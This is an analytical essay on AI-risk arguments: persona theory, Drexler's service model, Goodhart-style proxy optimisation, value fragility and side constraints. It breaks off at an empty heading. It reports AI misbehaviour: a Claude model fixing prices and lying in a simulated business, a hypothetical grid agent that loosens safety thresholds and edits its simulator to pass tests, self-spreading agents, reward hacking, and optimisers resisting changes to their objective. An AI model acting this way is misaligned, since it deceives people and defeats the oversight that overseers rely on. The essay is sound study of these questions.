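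If the theory is right, whether a system behaves like an optimiser depends on the character it plays. Most people in human text limit what they will do to achieve their goals, and a system playing a decent person should show similar restraint. Dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment. But human text also contains many ruthless characters. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This result fits both accounts, because an optimiser or an unscrupulous businessman would do the same.

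Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the underlying model might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. At the other, it might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a model trained to keep users chatting might learn to switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then steer towards holding attention, even though no character had that aim.

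In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to toss a coin. Heads means a dice problem, which the model likes, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the version without later training typically chose the two outcomes about equally often. Either the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles which.

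The 2026 paper *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that a persona is a fictional character generated by the model, so researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. A kind Assistant is therefore reassuring about takeover only as long as the model keeps producing that character.

The other limit that Marks and colleagues admit is that much more training after the pre-training stage may make their theory less accurate.

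### No example of a superintelligent character

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona theory as roughly true but argues that it will not make superintelligence safe. A language model's training data describes enormous numbers of people but contains no text by or about a real superintelligence. If reinforcement learning made Claude superintelligent, Claude would have to extrapolate from a human-like character to one that understands things no human does. The essay illustrates the problem by asking what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", a deliberately nonsensical phrase.

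The essay argues that a persona can restrain a system both when the system thinks of plans and when it chooses between them. If a robot running Claude is making coffee and a baby is in its way, a friendly Claude either never thinks of kicking the baby aside, or thinks of it and rejects the plan because of what would happen to the baby. Reinforcement learning makes both steps better at producing successful answers, but it doesn't change the character in anything like the way people would choose to grow wiser. The essay therefore predicts that the resulting values will differ from the values people would reach on reflection. It calls this difference fatal because it also argues that value is fragile.

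One commenter objected that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the essay compares AI training with a human alternative that it never specifies. Another doubted that a model would ever have to work out what a superintelligence would do. This commenter expected the motives that developers had strengthened all along to persist, and worried more about a persona that had only been showing off its virtue and would stop once powerful. Someone else suggested building AIs that do safety research at human level, which avoids the problem because human text contains plenty of examples of people with that ability.

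The essay gives a good reason not to assume that a persona's values will survive a large increase in ability. Its conclusion that the result would be fatal also depends on the claim that value is fragile. A superintelligent Claude whose values differed somewhat from most people's might still leave them free to live by their own, if its respect for their choices survived.

### Many services instead of one agent

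Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether superintelligence has to be an agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which a collection of AI services can do every task at a superhuman level. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can keep extending its abilities without any single system rewriting itself.

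His main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would end once it had translated the text. If developers train it for quality and efficiency, time spent planning for next week or acquiring more computers only lowers its score. Strong optimisation for a small task can therefore narrow what a system does.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the idea that every intelligent system will seek power. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small, short-term goal, and a system with such a goal has no use for long-term survival or extra resources. He accepts that goals of unlimited scope and duration do create those incentives. He also reports a warning from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that a goal can have a narrow subject and still require enormous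 resources. "Play the best possible game of chess" might justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery, whereas "find a good move within ten seconds on this computer" would not. A task therefore has to limit time and resources as well as subject.

In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler explains how bounded tasks could add up to something as ambitious as a Moon landing. Competing AI systems propose plans, people choose one with advice from other systems, specialised systems carry out parts of it within fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. The whole arrangement could still be described as maximising some utility function, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that this is true of any behaviour.

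Drexler wrote the 2019 report just before large language models became prominent. He imagined specialised systems, but developers now often train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. He regards the current practice of combining models and tools into workflows as a continuation of what he described. He argues that AI systems will find it hard to conspire if they are numerous and have different histories and roles, and that similarity makes conspiracy easier. Thousands of copies of one model are very similar, so this safeguard is weaker when developers use one model for many jobs. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that many AI agents can act together without any person intending it.

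Drexler does not rule out that people will build dangerous agents. He imagines a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid. He has since said that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. His proposal shows that AI can be highly capable without a single agent that has open-ended goals, but developers and their customers would still have to choose to do without one.

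### Dangerous plans from a system that wants nothing

The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model that only predicts text. It has no memory between uses, no wishes about the future and at most about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. When he asks for a better way, it generates a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

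That program is a simple agent, although no part of the model had the goal of creating one. The model had only identified a program that calls a language model as an effective way to get paperclips. In the story, the owner reads the code and decides not to run it. If he had run it, it might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. In the worst version, copies of the model detect that they are coordinating badly, write programs to fix this, and spread to every computer they can reach.

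The argument is that any system good enough at finding effective plans will find dangerous ones, whether or not it wants anything, because some dangerous plans are very effective. Suppose a model could suggest a million plans for getting paperclips, and 100 of them involve releasing an uncontrolled agent. A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of these. But if 50 of them are among the 100 most productive plans, a random pick from that top 100 would be dangerous half the time.

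This is a problem for Drexler because the request had a deadline and the model did nothing except answer. He would reply that people and rival systems inspect plans before anyone acts on them, and the owner in the story does this. The essay agrees that it is easier not to run the code when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone to run it. It then gives two cases in which the owner asks only for advice about a factory. In one, the model helps him invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions. In the other, it helps him improve ordinary computers, which somebody else uses to build a dangerous AI. Both dangers are real, but they depend on people making a further mistake, not on an AI system overriding human resistance.

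### What changes as tasks get longer

All these sceptical arguments face the objection that more reinforcement learning on long tasks will make models more goal-driven. Suppose a developer rewards a model for how much money a business has made after a year. Suppliers will go bankrupt and plans will fail in ways nobody could list beforehand, so the model can earn the reward reliably only if it keeps noticing what has gone wrong and finding another way to reach the same result. Soares has argued that this kind of persistence is all he means when he says a system wants something. A model trained this way may treat a person's objection as one more obstacle.

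Marks and colleagues accept that training can create goal pursuit without any human character to copy, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone. They suggest that language models might be different because later training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has, and because adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new agent. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in their pre-training text, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Adapting a character may also not be simpler for tasks that suit no human-like character, such as directly operating hundreds of factories at once.

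Turner concedes in his essay that training a network both to solve mazes and to write sonnets could strengthen thoughts about reward in either task, because it earns reward for both. Anything it learns about rhyme helps only with the sonnets. He adds that this training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

A model might be able to finish a month's work sooner by deceiving a colleague. If the persona theory continues to hold, the model will refuse to do so about as often as a person with the Assistant's character would, even after extensive training on such work. Marks and colleagues say they did not notice their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. That is only an impression, and experiments that measure how consistently models pursue goals are a better test. Byrnes expects that enough training on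 results would eliminate the refusals, except where the model thinks someone would catch it. Turner's argument implies that the model would care about something that went along with reward, perhaps finishing projects. It would then turn down a higher score for work it had not done, but it might still deceive the colleague.

Drexler's prediction is mostly about how people will organise the work. He expects them to divide a month-long project into tasks with their own budgets and reviews, because organisations already handle important projects that way. Developers could then reward each task separately, and no AI system would need to pursue the outcome of the whole project. But reviews cost money, and a company could save on them by trusting one agent with the whole project.

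## The view that hard optimisation imposes values whoever directs it

On this view, the danger comes from optimising the world very hard for any one set of values, whether an AI system, a company or a ruler chose them. Even if an AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, everyone else would have to live with the result. The argument starts from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures tend to fail once people turn them into targets.

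### Counting half of what matters

Suppose a town has 100 hectares of land and uses x hectares for farms and y for woods. The land's true value to the town is √x + √y, so each extra hectare of either kind adds less than the one before. Farmland is easier to price, so the town tells an AI planner to maximise x. The planner starts with 20 hectares of farms and 80 of woods.

| Farms (x) | Woods (y) | Planner's objective | True value |
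|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

For the first 30 hectares of farms, the objective and the true value rise together, so anyone checking on the planner would conclude that it was working well. By 80 hectares, the true value has fallen back to where it started. Clearing the last hectare of woods adds 0.05 to the value of the farms and takes 1 from the value of the woods, but the planner clears it anyway because it counts only farms.

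The same example can show a conflict between two people if x is the land that Anna uses as she likes and y is the land that Ben uses as he likes. A planner that works only for Anna also ends at (100, 0). This time nobody has made a mistake, since Anna has what she asked for, but Ben has no land left to live on in his own way. Goodhart's law alone implies only that people will dislike the outcome. It becomes an argument about imposed values when the objective leaves out other people's ability to run their own lives.

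### When the loss is guaranteed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In the paper's model, a person cares about L features of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any feature is always better for the person but uses up more of a limited budget. Each feature has a minimum value. The system keeps changing the world until it has maximised its objective.

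Every omitted feature ends at its minimum if this process settles. If some woodland were left, the system could still raise its score by clearing a little of it and using what this freed up to add farmland, so the process would not have settled.

A further theorem establishes how bad the final state is, which this one leaves open. It requires a condition that mathematicians call compactness, which means roughly that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. If this condition holds and at least one omitted feature has a low enough minimum value, optimisation will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level, however terrible.

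Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Utility is highest when each feature is 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, assuming the other two can't fall below zero. The site starts with diverse content and a healthy community, and the designers end up worse off than when they began, whichever two features they choose to include.

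The assumptions are strong. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, warned that a casual reader could overestimate what it shows, because so much depends on every feature being strictly good and strictly costly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the floors are. Suppose the town begins with 20 hectares of farms, 20 of woods and 60 lying idle. The land is then worth 8.9, so the planner's final state, worth 10, is an improvement. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, and optimisation can obviously do harm within such limits.

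Neth proposes a different condition, that some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. When this holds, maximising the objective must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would. The town that starts with 80 hectares of woods meets this condition, since no plan without woods is worth more than 10, but the town with idle land does not. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It may do well at first, but if it ends up flooding journals with variations on one paper, no number of papers will make up for that.

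Freedom seems to meet Neth's condition for many people, who would rather live as they do now than in a much richer world where they had no say over their own lives. An optimiser whose objective left out freedom would therefore make them worse off in the end, however much wealth it produced. But the theorem is about the long run, and neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon the harm would begin without further assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

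One remedy is to keep changing the objective. The town could tell the planner to stop at 50 hectares and then count woods instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth replies that it requires people to measure every feature they care about, and they use a simplified objective because they can't. The remedy also requires that people stay able to change the objective, and a strong optimiser has a reason to prevent that, given Bostrom's list of useful means.

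### How much information a safe objective needs

Language models show the same rise and fall. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Optimising hard against the weaker reward model eventually lowered the answers' scores on the stronger one, whether they trained the language model further or generated many answers and kept the one the weaker model scored highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that hard optimisation finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and that superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores of such answers.

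*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to explain how an AI could go from giving bad answers to causing a catastrophe. In its example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and gets credit for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent would have to be competent to black out a country this way, because an incompetent one could hardly get a change to the code accepted.

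Someone could forbid this particular trick, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues put a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × d.

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, and d grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The 1/p appears because the objective has to cover a great many contingencies, since a list of acceptable outcomes is useless if none of them is possible.

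The size of the bound depends on these numbers. Suppose a score of 0.5 is acceptable on a scale where 1 is best, and maximising an unrelated objective scores around 0.001. Then d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with a modern training set. Marklund and colleagues have much larger quantities in mind, perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

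The bound also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. But someone who hates blackouts in winter will also hate them in spring. Marklund and colleagues allow for this by grouping outcomes that are equally good, and argue that the bound can stay just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. That assumption seems wrong for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", because a competent agent can nearly always find some way to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues make a good case that nobody can list every failure in advance, but their case that a fixed objective must end in disaster is weaker.

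### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. An optimiser that had every human value except an aversion to boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever. One that didn't value consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that these are very particular changes, which remove something most people consider central, so they are weak evidence of what a small random error would do.

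Suppose the town's planner counts both farms and woods but gives farms twice the proper weight, so that it maximises 2√x + √y. It chooses 80 hectares of farms and 20 of woods, worth 13.4 out of a possible 14.1, so the wrong weight loses little value. Now suppose it maximises 1.01x + y. This objective weighs farms and woods almost equally but ignores the fact that each extra hectare of either is worth less than the last. The planner clears all the woods, because under this objective a hectare of farms always scores slightly higher than a hectare of woods.

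Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is a variant of Goodhart's law called extremal Goodhart. Two rankings of outcomes can agree on all the familiar cases but disagree on the extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser looks for extremes. For example, an employer might hire on a test score that combines skill and luck. Among ten applicants, the top scorer is probably skilled. Among ten million, the top scorer might mainly be lucky, if astonishing luck is more common than astonishing skill. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar result for AI training. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, harder optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. Extremal Goodhart is therefore a real possibility, but we can't assume it without knowing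 how the errors are distributed.

People who call value fragile often conflate several claims that Carlsmith separates. One is that if two sets of final values differ slightly, a future optimised extremely hard for one will be nearly worthless by the standards of the other. Another is that people who differ slightly now would still differ after they had thought everything through. The conclusion that your neighbour's ideal future would be worthless to you depends on both claims. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on the same person would often end up with the same values, and he would not be surprised to find many other people's ideal futures pretty great.

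Carlsmith also asks whether anyone will optimise that hard. An AI system with slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness might behave much like an honest and helpful one in a wide range of situations, and go wrong only when it searched among extreme options. Some values are also not fragile. For example, a system that wants at least one paperclip leaves nearly everything for others. Carlsmith suggests that even a small amount of concern for what others want could remove much of the problem, and the view that an optimiser can leave others free starts from this idea.

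### Other people as paperclip maximisers

If small differences in values do ruin the future under extreme optimisation, other people are a threat as well as AI systems. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) explores this implication. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for Yudkowsky's refusal to trust that either nature or intelligence will produce anything good unless someone steers it. The "even deeper" version extends this distrust to other people.

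Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with an eternity of the same perfect experience, or with a blissful life inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gave as examples of futures that had lost their value. If these friends would still think so on reflection, they are to Yudkowsky much what a paperclip maximiser is to everyone else. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. The two groups may read the same blogs and give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Selfish people conflict even more directly, because each wants good things for themselves.

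Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's tangled drives to settle, as it reflects, into goals that nobody intended. Carlsmith points out that human drives are tangled too, and that people also resolve the conflicts between them in ways that depend on accidents. Humans start out much closer to one another than to an AI system, but nobody has shown that they are close enough. Taken far enough, this reasoning would leave your present self as the only safe dictator, because even a book or a love affair might slightly change your values by next year.

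Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create something far better than paperclips if they had the universe to themselves. He takes the absurdity of the conclusion as a reason to doubt the standard that led to it, which is whether someone would be safe to make dictator of everything. Nobody meets that standard, and human societies have never relied on anyone meeting it, but rely partly on a balance of power.

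One commenter on the essay went further and concluded that the argument has a mistake somewhere. If powerful beings with different values always made things worse for you, the commenter reasoned, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, since every birth slightly reduces your share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. A simpler explanation is that none of those 8 billion people can optimise the whole world. New neighbours with different values usually bring trade and company, but they threaten your way of life when one of them can take control of it.

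### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who want to align AI are asking for too much control over future values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that our descendants were never going to be aligned with us, even without AI. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track economic and technological change. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If they do, people now alive may share the world with more powerful humans whose values they find alien.

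In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) suspects that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. Fifty years ago, the public thought it could picture a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and it basically voted no. Hanson writes that such fear might lead people who like the present to stop changing, or to set up central powers strong enough to control change worldwide and allow only what is widely approved. That would impose values on everyone born later, even without a misaligned AI.

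Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the worry seriously but disputes several steps in Hanson's argument. Hanson expects AI systems to have roughly human values because they will have to fit into jobs humans do now, and he expects laws to restrain AI systems as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that a system can fit into an economy without sharing the values of the people in it, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AI systems have most of the hard power.

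Carlsmith also questions how much we can learn from being glad that the ancient Greeks did not make our values more Greek. Almost anyone is glad that the process that produced their own values was left alone. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. He thinks the better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case leaving the future alone served his own deepest values. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks values change mainly through competition, chance and new technology, and only a little through reasoning. If he is right, we should expect to be horrified by our descendants' values even after careful thought, and it is hard to see why that is a reason to let those values develop.

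Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet for their consent, so consent doesn't settle the matter. Parents shape their children's values without permission, and most people don't call this tyranny. But those children can grow up to reject what they learned, with help from schoolfriends, books and other adults. A generation that used AI to fix its descendants' values permanently would take away that ability. Hanson's charge is strongest against such plans, and much weaker against an effort to stop AI systems from killing people.

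### What competition chooses

Even if nobody directs the future, competition can leave people with as little say in how they live as if someone had imposed values on them. Suppose two companies run social networks and both would prefer not to make them addictive. If one makes its network addictive anyway, it takes users from the other, which soon does the same, though neither the companies nor the users wanted this. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that competition works like this almost everywhere. He says that any competitor that sacrifices something good for power is more likely to win, so good things disappear over time.

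Alexander's remedy is to put one "Gardener" in charge of the universe to protect human values. Carlsmith observes that this risks another Stalin, as Alexander admits elsewhere in the essay. The Gardener would also hold the sort of power that Hanson fears. Carlsmith adds that the case for a Gardener depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well very intelligent systems would coordinate without a ruler.

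There are options between having one agent direct everything and leaving competition unrestricted. When governments banned leaded petrol, they stopped oil companies from competing in a way that poisoned children, without deciding where anyone should drive. A rule like that takes one option away from everybody and leaves the rest open. The argument about competition is therefore a good reply to Hanson's suggestion that we might let change run its course, but not a reason to optimise the whole world for a single objective.

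Having many powerful optimisers instead of one would not automatically help either. A universe shared between paperclip maximisers and staple maximisers would have no dictator, but people would be no better off than under a single maximiser.

### Asking everyone what they want

An optimiser might avoid imposing one party's values by serving everyone's. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an objective called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The aim is to keep programmers from writing their own morality into the system and to leave room for people to discover they were wrong.

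A system that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better still favours some values over others. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, for instance whether to include children, animals or AI systems, and what counts as improving a person's thinking. Members of a religious community, for example, might lose their faith if they knew more history. The system would then act on the wishes of the unbelievers they might have become, and the believers would have to live with a result they never agreed to, even if wiser versions of them would have agreed.

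Carlsmith raises another difficulty in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined one generation gaining the power to decide what all later generations would value, and he compared its leaders to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Coherent extrapolated volition would spread this power across everyone now alive. But they are few compared with all the people who might come after them, so even a perfectly democratic version would let a small minority decide for the rest.

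The proposal also leaves the system in charge. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's description of such a system as safe to let optimise every galaxy "without it accepting any human input trying to stop it". If it worked, people would get what they would have wanted, but they could not stop it if they changed their minds.

A less ambitious approach is to combine the preferences people already have. But there are many ways to combine them. Suppose three residents score three uses for a vacant plot of land:

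| Use | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Playground | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Concert hall | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In a majority vote, the car park beats each of the others by two to one. Adding up the scores favours the concert hall, and putting the worst-off person first favours the playground. Adding up the scores assumes that Cleo's 20 means more than three times as much as Ana's 6, which no measurement can establish without a judgement about how to compare them. People disagree about which method is fair, so whoever picks one takes a position on fairness. In a single town this matters little, because Ana and Ben can live without concerts and outvote Cleo next time. If a powerful system applied one method to everything, the people it disadvantaged might never get another chance to get what they want.

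Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to build AI systems that reflect many values at once. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a language model could do this. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as some population would. Each would make a model less likely to push everyone towards one opinion, but somebody must still judge which answers are reasonable, which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt, and which population to copy. For example, if 90% of people in a country despise a minority, a model that copies that population will express contempt in 90% of its answers about that minority.

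Pluralism is also easier in conversation than in action. A model can give one user the case for a dam and another the case against it, but the dam is either built or not. Any system making such a decision has to favour someone, as governments do now. Whether it imposes values then depends on how many decisions it takes away from people and whether they can later reverse them.

### Changing what people want

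A ruler or company could avoid the problem of conflicting preferences by changing people's preferences until everyone wanted what the objective favours, which would leave nobody to coerce. Lewis distinguished teaching people values from conditioning them. In an example Carlsmith takes from Lewis's book, a Roman father teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for his country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be true, but Lewis calls it propaganda if the father doesn't believe it and merely finds it useful that his son does.

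Like the second father, an optimiser that aimed only at changing minds would have no stake in whether what it said was true. Neth notes that language models trained on human feedback learn to flatter and deceive because users like it.

Suppose a chatbot tries to turn a user against an economic policy. It might argue openly, or it might slip in a point whenever the subject comes up, without revealing its aim. Hidden influence is closer to an imposition, because the user can't consent to something she doesn't know about. But telling her would not protect her much if the chatbot were far better at arguing than she was at checking its claims.

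An honest argument that changes someone's mind does not impose anything on them, because they can check the claims, ask someone else or end the conversation. The danger of imposing values grows as these options disappear, for example if one company's system talks to nearly everyone and picks its arguments for their effect, whether or not they are true. A person's idea of a good life is probably harder to shift than an opinion about economic policy, but AI tutors that raised a whole generation would have years with each child and nobody arguing the other side.

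## The view that an optimiser can leave others free

The town's planner clears the last hectare of woods because its objective gives it no reason to stop. Defenders of the fourth view attribute coercion to objectives of that kind and to the way a system pursues them. They think a system could optimise just as capably for an objective that includes other people's freedom. Making this case requires defining what it means to leave others free and explaining how to build that into a machine.

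### Law-abiding people who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith separates two worries that people often lump together as AI systems having "the wrong values". One is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will gain enough power to steer the future by their own values, making it nearly worthless by human standards. Societies have deep rules against killing and theft, and they let people use force against an attacker that they would otherwise forbid. They object much less to someone who merely wants different things.

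To test the second worry on its own, Carlsmith imagines a liberal society much like today's, but with a sect that arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind and meticulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips, which they store in neat boxes in their back gardens or, if they are richer, in warehouses. Their neighbours collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television while drunk. A liberal would say that making paperclips, like collecting stamps, is nobody else's business.

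Someone who wanted to stop the sect would have what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs. Most ways of ranking whole worlds include many such preferences. For example, a powerful system whose objective is total pleasure has a reason to interfere with a man watching television if he would get more pleasure from Mozart, and with anyone else who could be getting more pleasure than they are. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to take people's homes apart to make paperclips.

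Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other people's preferences some weight of their own. He takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he disliked. They agreed that Fridman would not slaughter the aliens to escape. A nice person would treat the aliens' wish not to die as a reason in itself not to kill them, whatever he thought of their society. But Carlsmith does not want anyone to serve only other people's preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

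The sect then becomes powerful. Its members are cleverer and better organised than everyone else and have more children, and they come to own most of the capital through honest trade that leaves other people richer. Suppose everybody knows that the sect will keep to the rules for ever. Other people live as they like on what would now count as enormous estates, while most of the resources in reach become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land rather than to being invaded.

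Nobody in this story is coerced. Whether the sect imposes its values is less clear, because it also gains more and more influence over politics and public opinion. If it used a permanent majority to decide what every school taught, other people would have to live by its values even though it had broken no law.

Private space also has limits. Parents may not torture their children in their own home, and Carlsmith expects the same problem to arise with digital minds once a home computer can run one that suffers. He thinks outsiders may intervene in such cases, and notes that doing so often protects someone else's boundary. He also raises harder cases, such as whether wild animals own their territory and whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. Even building on your own land can cross a boundary, since a new block of flats can take sunlight from the house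 next door. A system that respected boundaries would need to answer questions like these, and any answers would favour some people's values over others'.

Another question is whom the optimiser should leave free. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would consult all of humanity and no AI systems. Carlsmith considers a case where people already share the world with intelligent AI systems whose interests matter morally. He objects that excluding these systems because their values would make the future worse by human standards would also justify excluding many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

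Carlsmith replies "maybe so" to Yudkowsky's view that AI systems will lack niceness by default. He also accepts that minimal respect for boundaries could lead to a bleak future, in which property is secure and laws pass democratically but love, joy and even consciousness have disappeared. Kind, capable people show that niceness is possible, but making a machine nice is an engineering problem.

### Scoring actions as well as results

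The paperclip maximiser has preferences only over how the world ends up, so breaking the law matters to it only if that changes the final number of paperclips. A utility function can also score what the agent does along the way. Suppose a trading system could earn £900,000 today by acting on an illegal inside tip, or £60,000 from the best legal trade.

| Rule the system follows | What it does | Profit |
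|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | Acts on the tip | £900,000 |
| Maximise profit minus £500,000 for an illegal trade | Acts on the tip | £900,000 |
| Do what a profit maximiser would do if that is legal, otherwise make no trade | Nothing | £0 |
| Make the most profitable legal trade | Makes the legal trade | £60,000 |

The second rule is a penalty, and a large enough gain outweighs it. The third is a side constraint, written as a utility function over actions. The system works out what trade a pure profit maximiser would make. If that trade is legal, making it scores 1. If it is illegal, making no trade scores 1. Every other action scores 0, so acting on the tip would score 0 even if it were worth £900 billion. A system following this rule is still an expected utility maximiser, and it earns as much as the unconstrained trader on every day when the best trade is legal. This doesn't settle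 whether others could exploit an agent with preferences like these.

The fourth rule earns more than the third, but both give up at least £840,000 when there is an inside tip. One way to get the third rule is to train a profit maximiser and then train a second system to copy its legal trades, but this takes two training runs instead of one. If the first system is capable enough to be dangerous, it may also do harm before anyone has copied it. Absolute rules also need a way to handle doubt. Almost any trade has a small chance of turning out to be illegal, so a system that avoided every such risk would never trade, while one that accepted a 1% risk would sometimes break the law.

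Microsoft has proposed a rule like the third one for its own language models in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026), a draft published for consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it also forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. The draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It is evidence of what one developer wants rather than of how any model behaves, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it was published.

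### A smaller set of moves

A chess program can be far better than any human and still pose no threat to its opponent, because however hard it optimises, all it can do is submit a legal move. Breaking into the opponent's computer or insulting him to break his concentration might win it more games, but no rule has to forbid these things because they are not among its options.

Microsoft AI has described a similar ambition for much more capable systems. It wants "humanist superintelligence" that tends to be specific to one domain and works within limits, rather than an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy. As with Drexler's translator, being narrow would make such a system only slightly less useful for many jobs, such as writing code.

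The protection depends on the list of options, though, and disappears as the list grows. If someone gives a chess-playing agent a command line so that it can install its own software, it can also edit the file that records the position. Companies want agents that can send email, spend money and run programs because those agents can do more. Restricting an agent to a narrow set of moves doesn't make it less useful in chess, where everything useful happens on the board, but would make it much less useful for running a company.

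### Approval for each step

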